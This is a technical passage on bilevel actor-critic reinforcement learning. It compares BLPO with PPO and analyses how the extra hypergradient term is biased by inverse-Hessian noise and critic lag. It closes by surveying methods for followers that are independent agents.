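Prakash and colleagues compared BLPO with PPO on simulated control tasks with 15 seeds each, training for 8 million steps on continuous tasks and 500,000 on discrete ones. The actor and critic were separate networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. BLPO never did worse than PPO. It learned significantly better policies on Walker2d and Hopper, needed fewer samples on both pendulum tasks, and matched PPO on Acrobot and a humanoid stand-up task. BLPO took longer to run, most noticeably on simple tasks, where simulation takes little of the total time.

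Prakash and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. A nested critic without the extra term did worse than full BLPO on some tasks and as well on the others. Removing nesting but keeping the two learning rates also lowered performance on the tasks they show. Replacing Nyström with conjugate gradient made some runs unstable and never improved the returns.

The last comparison changes the regularisation as well as the solver. The conjugate gradient version had no regularisation, while the Nyström version used $\lambda=50$. Zheng and colleagues needed $\lambda=500$ with conjugate gradient on continuous tasks, so the missing regularisation may explain some of the instability.

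BLPO's update also counts part of the gradient twice. Its first term is the ordinary policy gradient, averaged over all visited states, which already includes the critic's response when the critic is exact. In a problem with a single state, the critic is one number $w$ with best response $w^*(\theta)=J(\theta)$. The policy gradient term is $\nabla J$, and the extra term is the slope of $w^*$, which is also $\nabla J$, so the sum is $2\nabla J$. Prakash and colleagues cap the length of the whole update at that of the ordinary gradient, which removes the doubling in this example. In longer problems, the two terms weight the states differently, so the extra term changes the direction of the update, and the new direction is not guaranteed to be closer to $\nabla J$.

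### Ways the extra term goes wrong

A nearly singular Hessian amplifies small errors. In the one-step example at $\theta=0.01$, the Hessian is 0.0002, so an error of 0.01 in the mixed derivative shifts the actor's update by 0.5, when the true slope is only $-0.004$. Regularising with $\lambda=0.3$, the value Prakash and colleagues used for this example, reduces the shift to 0.0003 but also removes nearly all of the extra term at that point.

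Sampling noise in the second derivatives biases the extra term, even if each estimate is correct on average, because the term uses an inverse. Suppose the true curvature is 1 and a batch gives 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average inverse is then 1.33 instead of 1. If the batch gives 0.1 or 1.9, the average is 5.3. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating each factor of the extra term from independent simulator runs, which stops errors in different factors from combining but doesn't correct the bias of the inverse. They don't determine how large a batch has to be for a good Hessian estimate. BLPO has a further bias because it reuses the same trajectories for two factors that should be independent, which Prakash and colleagues accept to save data.

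A critic far from its best response gives the wrong total derivative, because the mixed derivative contains the critic's error. In the one-step example, the actor's update $-w-\tfrac35\theta$ is zero whenever $w=-\tfrac35\theta$, although the true slope there is $-\tfrac25\theta$. Near the solution, the actor and critic settle onto this line, where $w$ is three times the best response. The critic's learning speed then limits the actor's. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the extra term worked best with many critic steps.

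### Weighing the gains against more critic training

Step-size separation and the extra gradient term both reduce the damage from a critic that lags, but the extra term can remove the need for separation. In the earlier quadratic game $f=-1.5x^2+2xy-0.5y^2$, GDA converges only if the follower is more than three times as fast as the leader. With the extra term, the leader's equation becomes $x'=-x$, whatever $y$ is, so the pair converges at every ratio $\tau$. However, the extra term uses second derivatives, while GDA with $\tau=9$ also converges in this game without cycling and needs only first derivatives.

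Some actors, such as the start-weighted actor discussed earlier, follow the wrong gradient even after the critic has converged, so more critic training cannot help them. But most actor-critic methods use the policy gradient theorem, which already includes the critic's response to changes in the policy. For these methods, the extra term can mainly correct for the critic's lag and approximation error, and more critic updates also reduce the lag.

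The experimental results are mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with plain actor-critic, the extra term improved results, even compared with taking 80 critic steps. BLPO beat the nested critic without the term on some tasks. But in Wen and colleagues' SAC tests, more critic updates helped and the extra term did not. Prakash and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Lorraine and colleagues that using the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian worked as well as conjugate gradient. If the exact inverse matters that little, some of the benefit may come from a rough correction, or from damping, instead of an accurate total derivative.

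Increasing the number of critic updates is therefore the better first step, since it requires no second derivatives and adds only one setting to tune. The extra term is worth trying if the returns still oscillate. In a fair test, the baseline has the same critic learning rate and number of critic updates, and the comparison covers both samples and computing time.

### Followers that are separate agents

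When the follower is an independent agent with its own goals, the leader may be unable to speed up the follower's learning. Recent methods for this setting estimate the extra term from the follower's behaviour. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* does this without an inverse Hessian or repeated visits to the same state, and its method outperformed a partial-gradient leader in tests with 10 seeds. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* also infers the follower's unknown reward from its trajectories. In *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025) instead use only the leader's partial gradient for a game with a very large population of followers. They prove convergence by assuming that this gradient approximates the total derivative well enough.
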